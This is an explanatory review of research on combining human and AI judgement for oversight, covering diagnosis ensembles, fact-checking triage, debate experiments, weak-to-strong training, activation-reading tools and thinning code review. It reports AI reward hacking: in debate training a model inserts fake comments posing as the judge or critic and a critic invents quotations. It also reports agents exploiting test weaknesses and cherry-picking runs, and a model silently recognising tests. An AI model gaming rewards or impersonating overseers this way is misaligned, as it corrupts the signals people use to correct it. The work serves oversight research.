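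Suppose three equally weighted diagnosticians each rank a different condition first (pneumonia, a heart attack and an inflamed heart lining), but all rank a blood clot in the lung second. The clot gets 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 points and each of the others gets 1, so the group's leading diagnosis is one that nobody ranked first.

The researchers set the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. A correct diagnosis added more to a member's weight when more of the group got the case wrong. In a group of three, the only member to get a case right gained two thirds of a point, but if all three were right, nobody gained any. Each model had its own weight, while all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

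Mixed groups beat groups made up only of physicians or only of models. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. A single physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those missed cases, and a group of five physicians in 55% to 65%. For the model that missed the fewest, this works out as follows:

| Lists combined | Share of cases in which at least one list contains the right diagnosis |
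|---|---|
| Best model alone | 66% |
| Best model and one physician | about 76% |
| Best model and five physicians | about 85% |

The last two figures are upper limits, since the scoring system did not always rank the right diagnosis highly enough to keep it on the final list. But adding a single physician improved the results of every model, even though most models were better than the average physician. The models tended to make the same mistakes as one another, whereas physicians and models usually made different ones, and this low correlation between errors makes a group more accurate than its members.

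The gain was largest for the worst model and smallest for the best, and all five models are now more than two years old. Zöller and colleagues think their figures probably overstate the benefit in a clinic, because the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value and left out many ordinary ones. Vito Trianni, one of the researchers, said in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* that the approach could transfer to law, disaster response and climate policy. Those fields would first need a standard vocabulary like medicine's SNOMED CT, so that a program could recognise when two experts had proposed the same policy.

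### Sending doubtful cases to people

Asking several people about every case is expensive, and unnecessary if the AI is usually right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried asking people only about the cases where the AI was unsure. The task was to check 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written for users. An AI system searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. They used the share of its verdicts that agreed as the measure of its confidence.

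The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of online workers about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences improved overall accuracy by

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points,

to 89.3%. The researchers picked a threshold that worked best on these same sentences, which flatters the result a little, although a range of other thresholds also produced a gain.

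They then tested nine ways for the AI to help the workers with the difficult sentences. Only showing the search results and quotations that the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, improved accuracy significantly. This raised the workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but reduced accuracy when it was wrong. Showing two opposing cases, as in a debate, made no difference.

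Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from workers who saw only the evidence. Part of that gain may have come from practice, since many of these workers could have taken part in the earlier rounds. When the researchers later retested the pool, workers without help had improved so much that showing the evidence no longer raised accuracy, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence lowered it. An institution would therefore have to keep testing whether its AI tools still help its staff.

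### The October 2026 study of oversight tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried similar methods on 1,886 questions that covered fact-checking, which suits people with a search engine, but also specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. Sending people the questions the AI was unsure about raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

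*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger follow-up study of tasks that overseers of AI might face. Its 3,957 items included judging whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and whether an AI agent was secretly doing something it shouldn't. In total, 416 people made 35,613 judgements. For each item, three people answered without AI help, three others with one kind of AI help, and another three with a second kind. The most common answer in each group counted as the human answer.

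They define two quantities. The opportunity is the share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong, so choosing the human answer would correct a mistake. The risk is the share on which people are wrong and the AI is right, so choosing the human answer would introduce one. These are the results for people without help and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
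|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect selector, which always chose the right answer when either people or the AI had it, would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. That is far better than either alone, although the two were about equally accurate.

Some of the opportunity is luck, however. Many items had only two possible answers, so a person guessing at random would be right on about half of those the AI got wrong. No real selector could know which guesses to trust, so 78.0% overstates what a working system could achieve.

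But people correctly refused 48 unsafe household tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. People's mistakes also overlapped less with each model's than the two models' mistakes did with each other (the correlation was 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash). On seven of the eight sets of tasks, people corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate overall.

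### What AI help did to people's corrections

In the first kind of help that Shi and colleagues tested, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each, in random order and without showing its confidence. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their answers became more like Sonnet's, so their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items that Sonnet got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that it got wrong.

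Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so this reduces the most a perfect selector could gain from 12.7 percentage points (0.347 × 0.367) to 7.1 (0.347 × 0.206), and lowers the best possible score from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

The second kind of help broke each task into smaller questions and left people to answer those that Gemini was unsure about. People's overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but where Gemini was wrong it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that people were catching far fewer of the AI's errors. In one set of tasks, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

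In one item, a chatbot gave a user advice that assumed he was male, then told him it had no information about his gender. All three people who judged the item without help called this deceptive. The AI's list included both verdicts, but two of the three people who saw it chose the wrong one. Offering alternatives was supposed to prevent such errors, but on the deception items where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

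### Choosing between the answers

Shi and colleagues also tried to build the selector, using rules such as taking the human answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. They tested 260 combinations of task set, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or AI alone, whichever was better. Some combinations improved on both. When the researchers pooled all the test items, the best rule for Sonnet and unassisted people gained about one point, compared with twelve for a perfect selector.

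The rules failed mainly because the AI was often confidently wrong. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five on 39 of the unsafe household tasks that people had judged correctly, so a rule based on agreement between its answers kept the wrong one. People could be confidently wrong too. On some logic puzzles, two people agreed on the wrong answer, "unknown", and outweighed a correct but less consistent AI. One rule learned to choose Gemini every time, so it used none of the human answers.

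The study's participants were crowd workers, paid $15 for a session of about an hour, and trained auditors might defer less. Shi and colleagues recruited people for each condition separately and could not establish that assignment was random, so the fall from 36.7% to 20.6% may partly reflect differences between the groups. Neither kind of help could search the web, which probably made both worse on factual questions. Still, the finding is more believable because it agrees with Jain and colleagues' experiments and with those on deference.

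The researchers also picked tasks on which a model scored below 70% in a trial run. They rejected a test of finding sabotage hidden in programs because the model already scored 95.8%. The opportunity of 12.7% therefore applies to tasks on which AI still makes many mistakes. The researchers also used cheaper models than the best now available.

### Keeping an advantage as AI improves

As with chess players and their engines, people who get no worse still add less as the AI improves. In Shi and colleagues' study, people without help were right on 36.7% of the AI's mistakes and wrong on 23.7% of its correct answers. The table shows what would happen if those two rates stayed the same:

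| AI's accuracy | Opportunity | Risk | Harmful disagreements for each useful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 7.3% | 19.0% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 3.7% | 21.4% | 5.8 |
| 99% | 0.4% | 23.5% | 64 |

A selector improves on the AI only if it is more likely to choose the human answer in a useful disagreement than in a harmful one, by at least the ratio in the last column. That ratio is about six when the AI is 90% accurate and 64 when it is 99% accurate. Reviewers who rarely spoil a correct answer would reduce the risk. An AI whose confidence reliably fell when it was about to make a mistake, as in the fact-checking study, would also help.

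*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a general model of advice. A person working with AI can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone only while the AI's ability stays below a certain level. That level is lower the more the person's information overlaps with the AI's. A physician who examines the patient should therefore remain useful for longer than one who reads the same notes as the system. An institution could preserve this advantage by giving staff sources of information that the AI doesn't have.

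Different information is not enough if people stop using it once they see the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence instead of the AI's verdict and asking for their own judgement first. They recommend testing both methods on cases where the AI is confident but wrong. Developers might also train AI systems to make different mistakes from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models did not meet the conditions for a gain from combining human and AI judgement on forecasting questions, and that prompting them to make different mistakes had limited effect.

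Jain and colleagues argue that people will always know their own preferences best. This is a good reason to ask the people a decision affects, but not necessarily to ask a committee on their behalf. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, Sonnet and groups of humans guessed which of two replies a user had preferred. Sonnet was right on 53.4% of the test items and the human groups on 46.1%. Neither could see the earlier conversation, which might have explained the user's choice.

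## Experiments in which people judge stronger systems

To test whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, researchers need questions that the supervisors cannot answer reliably but somebody else can. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, because the AI system's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts work with the AI system to find answers, and experts, who take no part in that work, provide the standard for judging the answers. For example, first-year medical students could question an AI model about difficult cases, and experienced specialists could then mark the students' diagnoses. If the students came close to the specialists' accuracy, the method of oversight would have made up for most of their lack of expertise. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same design to test whether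 users who know little about software can get a strong model to produce what they have in mind, with an expert judging how close the result comes.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching in 2022 and found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two follow-up studies in which people who received extra help had no overall advantage. In the second study, an AI model wrote guidelines for researching each question, but experts thought many of them were unhelpful. The model whose answers people judged was also already highly accurate, so they had few mistakes to correct.

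Sandwiching works only while some experts are still better than the AI. Nobody could mark a superintelligence's answers, so researchers have to hope that methods letting students supervise today's models would also let specialists supervise much stronger ones.

Most later experiments tested debate, usually against consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In the typical trial between 2022 and 2024, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not seen, and could show the judge verified quotations. Debates of one or two turns did not make judges more accurate, but longer ones did better than consultancy, and more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026),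 in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. On mathematics, code and logic problems, where the debaters had no hidden text, judges often did about as well by answering the question themselves. An attempt in 2023 to train models for debate did not help judges significantly, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported success.

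### Debates about little-known science

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 human judges and no hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, printed human organs and supersonic aircraft. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government had paid for research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable.

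Each judge first stated their belief on a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. The judge then chose between two specific statements, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, and read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy defended one statement over three rounds, in at most 100 words per turn. The judge then chose again. Recording the first choice let the researchers separate what the debate changed from what the judge already knew.

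Of the 92 people who judged debates in the main experiment, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right after it. If debate made no difference, a change this large would occur by chance less than 3% of the time, after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than after debate. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers had similarly relied too much on an AI system that showed them its verdict and reasons.

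The published percentages also show how many judges changed their minds in each direction:

| | Right at first, then switched to the wrong answer | Wrong at first, then switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

The consultant defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, and it changed people's answers from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. People who read a debate rarely gave up a correct answer. This modestly supports the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

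Still, 57.6% is only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so their final accuracy was not clearly above chance or the 48.8% accuracy after consultancy. The evidence for debate therefore comes mainly from how judges changed their minds.

The low starting point was partly a result of the design. Carro and colleagues wanted about half the judges to begin with a mistaken general belief, so they randomly removed some members of any group that was too large. The judges who began with a correct general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Those who began with a mistaken one improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the false statement after reading the case against it. An institution whose staff started out better informed might therefore gain less than 16 points.

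Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. The 58.4% result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment, but the true difference between the two experiments could be anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

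The judges' confidence after a debate was more informative. Across the main experiment and the one in which people also discussed the debate, 61.3% of the judgements were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and send the others to someone else, but would first have to check that the AI systems had not learned to make people confidently wrong, as the consultants sometimes made them.

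These questions were simpler than most that overseers face. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. They also told participants not to look anything up, whereas a professional overseer could quickly check whether supersonic airliners had ever carried passengers. But the debaters argued for fixed statements, so the experiment did not test for judge hacking by debaters that can choose their claims.

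### Juries of people and juries of models

Carro and colleagues also examined whether several judges do better than one. They sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three, matching people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. A simple majority vote would have been right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote in proportion to the judge's confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

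Condorcet's theorem would predict most of the advantage over a single judge. Across the three experiments that supplied these groups, about 59% of individuals were right after reading the debate. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups by only two out of 72, so it is uncertain whether it works better than simple voting. The researchers formed the groups only on paper, after collecting the data.

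Talking about a debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. When small groups discussed a debate online for three to ten minutes, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Other participants talked with two AI models, each of which defended one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance. In both experiments, people were much more confident at the end than before the debate.

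The researchers gave the same debates to AI models that were generally weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these judges were far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate, probably because their training data included the facts. They had little to learn from a debate, so the results may not apply to questions the judge cannot answer from memory. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a mistaken or a correct general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's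 from 53.8% to 60.9%, but hardly changed that of the other three commercial models. Three small open-source models lost 8 to 11 points on average, depending on how the researchers instilled the belief.

Juries made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 showed the weakness expected from correlated errors. Seven copies did not do significantly better than three. When three copies had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In discussions without that requirement, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer gave it up 17.7% of the time. Discussion did help juries of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those models also had different instructions about whom to imitate, so the gain may not come from the mixture of models.

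### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues offer a more specific explanation of why debate helps some AI judges. In their experiment, a strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its answer. Another copy of that model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model, the judge, decided whether the answer was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic could help only with checking the answer.

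Adding the critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate for three of the five pairs of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often it rejected correct ones. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. Adding the critic made no measurable difference for the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written.

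A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the two conditions are easy to test. Before relying on an AI critic, a software firm could give the critic and the reviewers programs with known bugs, see which found more, and then watch whether the reviewers tested the critic's claims or repeated them.

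### Training with debate

People cannot judge every attempt a model makes during training, because there are many attempts and a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Developers can instead have another AI model judge the attempts, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them and score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

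*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent makes this harder. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed the same throughout. They knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

In the baseline, a single player, Alice, wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate version, a second player, Bob, first wrote a critique of her solution. Both were the same model with different instructions, and both learned during training. The judge considered each solution eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, Alice received 6/8 = 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model with rewards based on the correct answers. These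 were the results on problems that the models had not seen in training:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy | What happened with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between the first and last methods (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues measured reward hacking separately, by tracking how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth. The match got steadily worse in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer under debate. This stability matters more in practice than the two extra points of accuracy, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and may go on training a model that is getting worse while its rewards rise.

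In the baseline, Alice learned to write comments as if they came from the judge or from Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tricks did not appear in the debate version, although Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed.

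Bob learned to fool the judge. He sometimes pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. His original instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, because he got a higher reward when the judge rejected them. In early trials with no word limit, he won on almost every problem by writing very long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words kept this under control, but they could also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake.

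The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, and Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution. Allowing Alice to reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and her accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the standard judge and no reply. Some of her replies made accusations in capital letters.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post of the same title why they can tolerate some of this. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer, so only the quality of her answers matters. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who must make the strongest case whatever the truth. But if a word limit stops him from making a valid objection, a flawed solution may earn a reward. In a related experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth. He learned very slowly,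 even though he could learn to recognise which solutions were correct. A critic that knows an answer is wrong may therefore still be unable to persuade a weak judge.

Other attempts have had mixed results. In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on the prover-estimator version of debate and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. All of this work also depends on the two sides competing, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that systems that were already misaligned could easily collude.

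Under this approach, people would design the rules of the debate and audit samples of the results, while an AI judge gave the individual verdicts. An institution could handle far more work that way, but it would no longer be an augmented institution for those verdicts. Its auditors would also still need an independent way to detect the judge's mistakes. In competition mathematics, they can check verdicts against known answers. Kenton and colleagues have yet to show that debate works on tasks without clear answers, where oversight is most needed.

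### Weak teachers and strong students

Debate tries to give a weak supervisor better information. Weak-to-strong training instead accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and tries to stop the stronger model from learning them. Researchers usually have a small model label examples and then train a larger model on those labels. They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best achievable accuracy − teacher's accuracy),

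where the best achievable accuracy is what the larger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best achievable accuracy is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave this problem to people and AI agents. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

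One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, uses the teacher's confidence and the larger model's preference before training to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. If the teacher's confidence was low and the larger model strongly preferred the other reply, the method moves the label towards that reply. This works only if the larger model's initial preferences already contain useful information about the question. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a percentage point, which could have been noise. They found that the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels, though they suspect a better way of eliciting those preferences would help.

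The agents' best method generalised to separate mathematics and programming tasks. But the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see how each scored against the correct labels. People overseeing a superhuman system would have no such scores. The agents also exploited weaknesses in the test. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so they could ignore the teacher. They also reran methods with different random starting points and kept the runs that scored best. Somebody had to recognise that these high scores did not show progress in supervision. Wen and colleagues conclude that the hard part of such research is shifting from having ideas to designing tests that agents cannot exploit.

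Another approach is to discard or correct bad supervision before training begins. *Trust Functions* (2026) does this by estimating when to trust the weak teacher.

People can also be weak teachers when a task spans several fields and no expert knows them all. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) makes use of experts who can rule out a wrong answer without knowing the right one. A heart specialist, for example, may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease but be unable to say what the illness is. In the simplest case, a question has K possible answers and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones, chosen at random. An AI system that makes a mistake will then pick the ruled-out answer once in every K − 1 mistakes, on average. If m is the share of questions on which it picks the ruled-out answer, its accuracy is

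1 − (K − 1) × m.

With five possible answers and m = 5%, the system is right 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 80% of the time. A hospital could estimate this even if no single doctor could diagnose every case. But it would need nearly five times as many cases as with full diagnoses to get the same precision, and it still wouldn't know which of the other answers were wrong.

### Reading a model's internal activity

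A judge in a debate sees only what the debaters write. This limitation is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Overseers therefore want to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output.

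*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to turn a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into text. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both when the reconstruction is close to the original. Similarly, if someone translates a French letter into English and someone else translates it back, and the second French letter closely matches the first, the English version has probably kept most of the meaning.

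Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model took a situation to be a test, though it had not written this in its reasoning. This matters to a human judge because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and those agents did better than agents without it.

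However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the part of the network examined, so auditors should look for repeated themes and confirm them independently. Using the translation tool in training could also make it less useful. If developers rewarded a model for activations that the tool described as harmless, the model might learn to produce such activations without behaving any better, which would be the same kind of reward hacking with the tool in place of the judge.

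Simpler tools look for one signal. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal pattern that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes, small programs that detect this pattern while a model runs. Such a probe could alert a judge to check a persuasive solution more closely, even if the judge could not find the flaw unaided. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

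Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

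## Observation: software, mathematics and peer review under AI output

Institutions mostly oversee AI by having people read what it produces, because tools for reading a model's internal activity are still unreliable. The best record of how well this works comes from software projects, which log who proposed each change, who reviewed it and what the reviewers said.

### Fewer comments per line of code

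Programmers propose a change to a shared program in a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the change is merged into the main code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined pull requests in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the nine months to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

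By the end, 17% of the pull requests showed traces of AI use, which is a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. Human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the 2024 rate on pull requests with these traces, and to 46% on the rest.

Reviewers may be writing as many comments as ever but spreading them over more code. Contributors who showed signs of using AI typically submitted about three times as much code as in 2024. At 36% of the old rate, that code would attract 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 times as many comments, though the calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average. AI-written code may also contain more routine lines that need no comment. The fall to 46% is more surprising. Some of that code probably came from AI too, but the figure suggests that reviewers also give less attention to human-written code when they have a lot of AI code to review.

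Scrutiny was weakest for 42 accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. The share of their pull requests that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30%, though it was nearer 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. Only 3% to 7% of these accounts' pull requests received a comment on a specific line, compared with 20% to 26% of other people's. Bodkin and colleagues defined the group by volume alone, so many of these pull requests may be routine updates that hardly need review.

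### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. Because output also rose for reasons that affected everyone at once, the researchers estimate AI's own contribution as a range, from a 1.5-fold to a 2.1-fold increase.

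The company as a whole was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment from 39% to 21%. Because the total had tripled, the change is easier to see in numbers of pull requests:

| What human reviewers did | Before, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, for the 310 that replaced them |
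|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

So people commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Automated reviewers partly made up for this by covering 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%, though it is unclear how much protection they gave.

Approving without comment can be sensible if reviewers have learned that an AI agent's work is usually good. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, compared the same reviewers' earlier and later reviews of agents' pull requests in open-source projects. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The pull requests had not become shorter, and approval of human-written ones fell over the same period. Pull requests also waited much longer for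 a review, which is part of why Yu and colleagues think growing workloads made approval a habit, but better agents could also explain some of the rise.

AI-written code seems to take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-written pull requests get no review. Both can be true if reviewers with too little time read a few changes carefully and let the others through.

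### What a steady revert rate can hide

Developers often revert, or undo, a merged change that turns out to be bad. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, even as human review decreased. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the comments that human reviewers stopped making had never caught many problems, or the automated reviewers caught the same ones.

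But developers can only revert faults they have noticed. Suppose that five changes in every hundred contain a serious fault and developers soon notice 40% of these, so they revert two. If weaker review lets through ten faulty changes in every hundred, but developers now understand the code less well and notice only 20%, they still revert two. The revert rate is the same, although the number of unnoticed faults has risen from three to eight.

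One figure from the company leaves this possibility open. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while pull requests overall grew 1.8-fold. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones that AI introduced. The researchers lacked the records to distinguish these explanations, and they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

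Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Most of the extra code may have been waiting for people to test it and decide what to do with it, or it may not have been worth much. Neither explanation would show how many faults the code contained.

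A firm could estimate how many faults its reviewers miss by planting harmless ones and counting how many they catch. If they find 30 of 50 planted faults along with 60 real ones, they are catching about 60%, so there were probably about 100 real faults and about 40 remain. The estimate of remaining faults is too low if the planted faults are easier to find than real ones. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal, oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and sees whether the usual checks would catch it.

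### Comprehension audits

Reviewers can also approve work that nobody on the team understands. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average.

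As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose the comprehension audit, an oral examination of the people who directed a piece of work and accepted the result. An independent auditor picks a contribution, such as a new training method, and prepares questions before telling the team. The examination follows at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram, and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. For every important part of the design and code, at least one of them must be able to explain what it does, why the team built it that way and how it could fail. They do not have to explain a trained model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands.

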